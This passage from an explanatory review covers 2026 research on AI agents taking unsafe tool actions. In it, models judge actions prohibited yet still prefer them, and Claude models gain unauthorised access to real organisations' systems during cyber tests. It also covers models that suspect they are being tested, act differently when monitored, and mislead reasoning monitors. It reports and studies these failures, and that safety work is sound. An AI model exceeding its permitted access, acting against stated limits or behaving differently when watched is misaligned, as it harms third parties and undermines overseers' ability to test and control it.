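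When tools were available, the signal weakened in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, the signal tended to be weaker in runs with unsafe calls. If you picked one run with an unsafe call and one without at random, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time.

The researchers then reset the signal to its strength in chat to see whether the unsafe calls would stop. This eliminated only 13 to 34 per cent of them in four models and 90 per cent in Gemma, though Gemma had made only about 40. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80 per cent of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

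The name "refusal signal" may also be misleading. Removing the signal entirely made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, although one would expect fewer refusals if the signal simply caused them.

### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

A common proposal is to have an agent check its own plan before acting. This helps only if a correct judgement influences what the agent then does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models in a simulated workspace. Each scenario included an action that the model could take but the stated policy prohibited. The researchers asked the model to label the action "allow" or "block", and separately measured how much probability it gave to that action and to the alternatives.

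In 16 of 60 scenarios, Qwen3-32B preferred an action it judged to be prohibited. Mistral Small did so in 35 and Gemma 3 in all 60. Gemma 3's result may reflect the scenarios as much as the model, and nobody carried out any of the actions.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that the model still keeps track of the policy when it chooses an action, which counts against forgetting as an explanation. From the model's internal numbers at that moment, they could tell prohibited actions from permitted ones fairly well. But when they altered those numbers in a way that strongly pushed the model's judgement towards "block", its preference moved only 1 to 4 per cent as much as it did under an alteration aimed at the preference itself.

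A written verdict worked better. Adding the word "block" to the text the model was reading shifted its preference strongly. Self-checking might therefore help if the harness feeds the verdict back to the model, and it would be more dependable if the harness never ran an action the model had labelled "block".

Newer models show a related weakness. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models from mid-2026 three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best offer without falling for a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second AI gave the models advice, sometimes deliberately harmful. Without advice, the models succeeded on about 70 per cent of tasks. Harmful advice reduced that by 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advice, the models generally rated harmful advice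 as bad and helpful advice as good.

Robinson and colleagues then wrote a harness that used the models' own ratings to decide whether to follow the adviser. This helped restore most of the lost performance, which suggests the ratings contained useful information that the models had not used when acting. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### When refusal training carries over

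Text-based training is of some use for agents. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven small open models that had one tool, for fetching web pages. Each harmful request included the address of a page that would help with it. When the models called the tool on these requests, about a third of the calls came in a reply that also contained a written refusal.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call. In three models, the rate of tool calls on new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool on at least 95 per cent of harmless requests. Training on written refusals had made these models less likely to act on harmful requests, although all three still made some harmful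 calls.

The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled calls, and one called the tool noticeably less often overall. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same recipe, so a different recipe might have worked better or worse.

The same experiment gives a reason to keep testing text. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8 per cent of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so a test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it safest. But it often answered harmfully from memory instead, and 67 per cent of all its responses were harmful.

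### Weaknesses of these experiments

All five papers used imitation or simulated settings. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned data to anyone who asked, whereas a real hospital system would require a login and might reject the request. The results therefore show what models attempt, and the actual harm would often be smaller. It could also be larger, because most of the tests stopped after a few calls and could not detect harm from a series of individually harmless steps.

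In four of the five papers, the models are small, old or both. Gupta, Chen, Nawal and their colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, which companies don't provide for their strongest systems. Cartagena and Teixeira tested leading models, but newer ones have since replaced all six. The precise rates are therefore a poor guide to the agents people use now, but Robinson and colleagues' results and the incidents below make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared.

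The most serious problem with comparing chat and tool use is the difference in how requests are worded. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the chat requests never mentioned tools, while the others named the tools to use. Some of the 52 per cent for Qwen could be due to this difference, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira partly addressed this by naming the tools in only half of their requests. Of their six models, only GPT-5.2 behaved significantly differently when the tools were named.

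The rules that *Mind the GAP* uses to detect unsafe calls wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of runs with legitimate requests, and 14 per cent of DeepSeek's. These error rates are too low to explain the main results, but DeepSeek's higher rate makes its comparison with the other models less certain.

### Simulations that turned out to be real

Testing actions instead of words removes one difference between the test and real use, but the test still takes place in a simulation. In 2026, several cybersecurity tests accidentally showed how models behave when a supposed simulation is real.

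OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. In all four incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

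Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

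An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Stated limits also worked well for the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested.

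Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. However, a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The models were working on cyberattack exercises with their usual safeguards off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

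The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. This time, the model's internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

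AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often went ahead even when it would say, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Chen and colleagues measured a similar gap in small models, but those models only gave the actions a high probability, while this far more capable model took them.

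### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would have done in a real one.

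XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

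A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic tries to detect whether the suspicion influenced a choice by looking for signs in the model's internal numbers. It found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

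The direction matters a great deal. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of test cases but only 10 per cent of real ones. The rates of harmful action in this table are invented.

| | Harmful when it suspects a test | Harmful when it doesn't | Rate in testing | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion makes it careful | 0% | 25% | 1% | 22.5% |
| Suspicion makes it reckless | 30% | 2% | 29% | 5% |

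Both rows are plausible. In the first, a dangerous model is careful because it thinks someone is grading its conduct, so the test makes it look almost harmless, much as an attentive safety driver can hide a car's mistakes. In the second, the model takes risks because it assumes that nothing is real, including its targets, so the test exaggerates the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against using the second row to dismiss bad test results, an excuse that would always be available. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. The 2026 incidents support them, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification while it was acting on real systems.

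Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic ran on the incident transcripts. These monitors read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

More realistic tests would reduce suspicion, but Anthropic says building tests that represent real use is an open research problem. Developers can restrict what a model can reach without solving that problem. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
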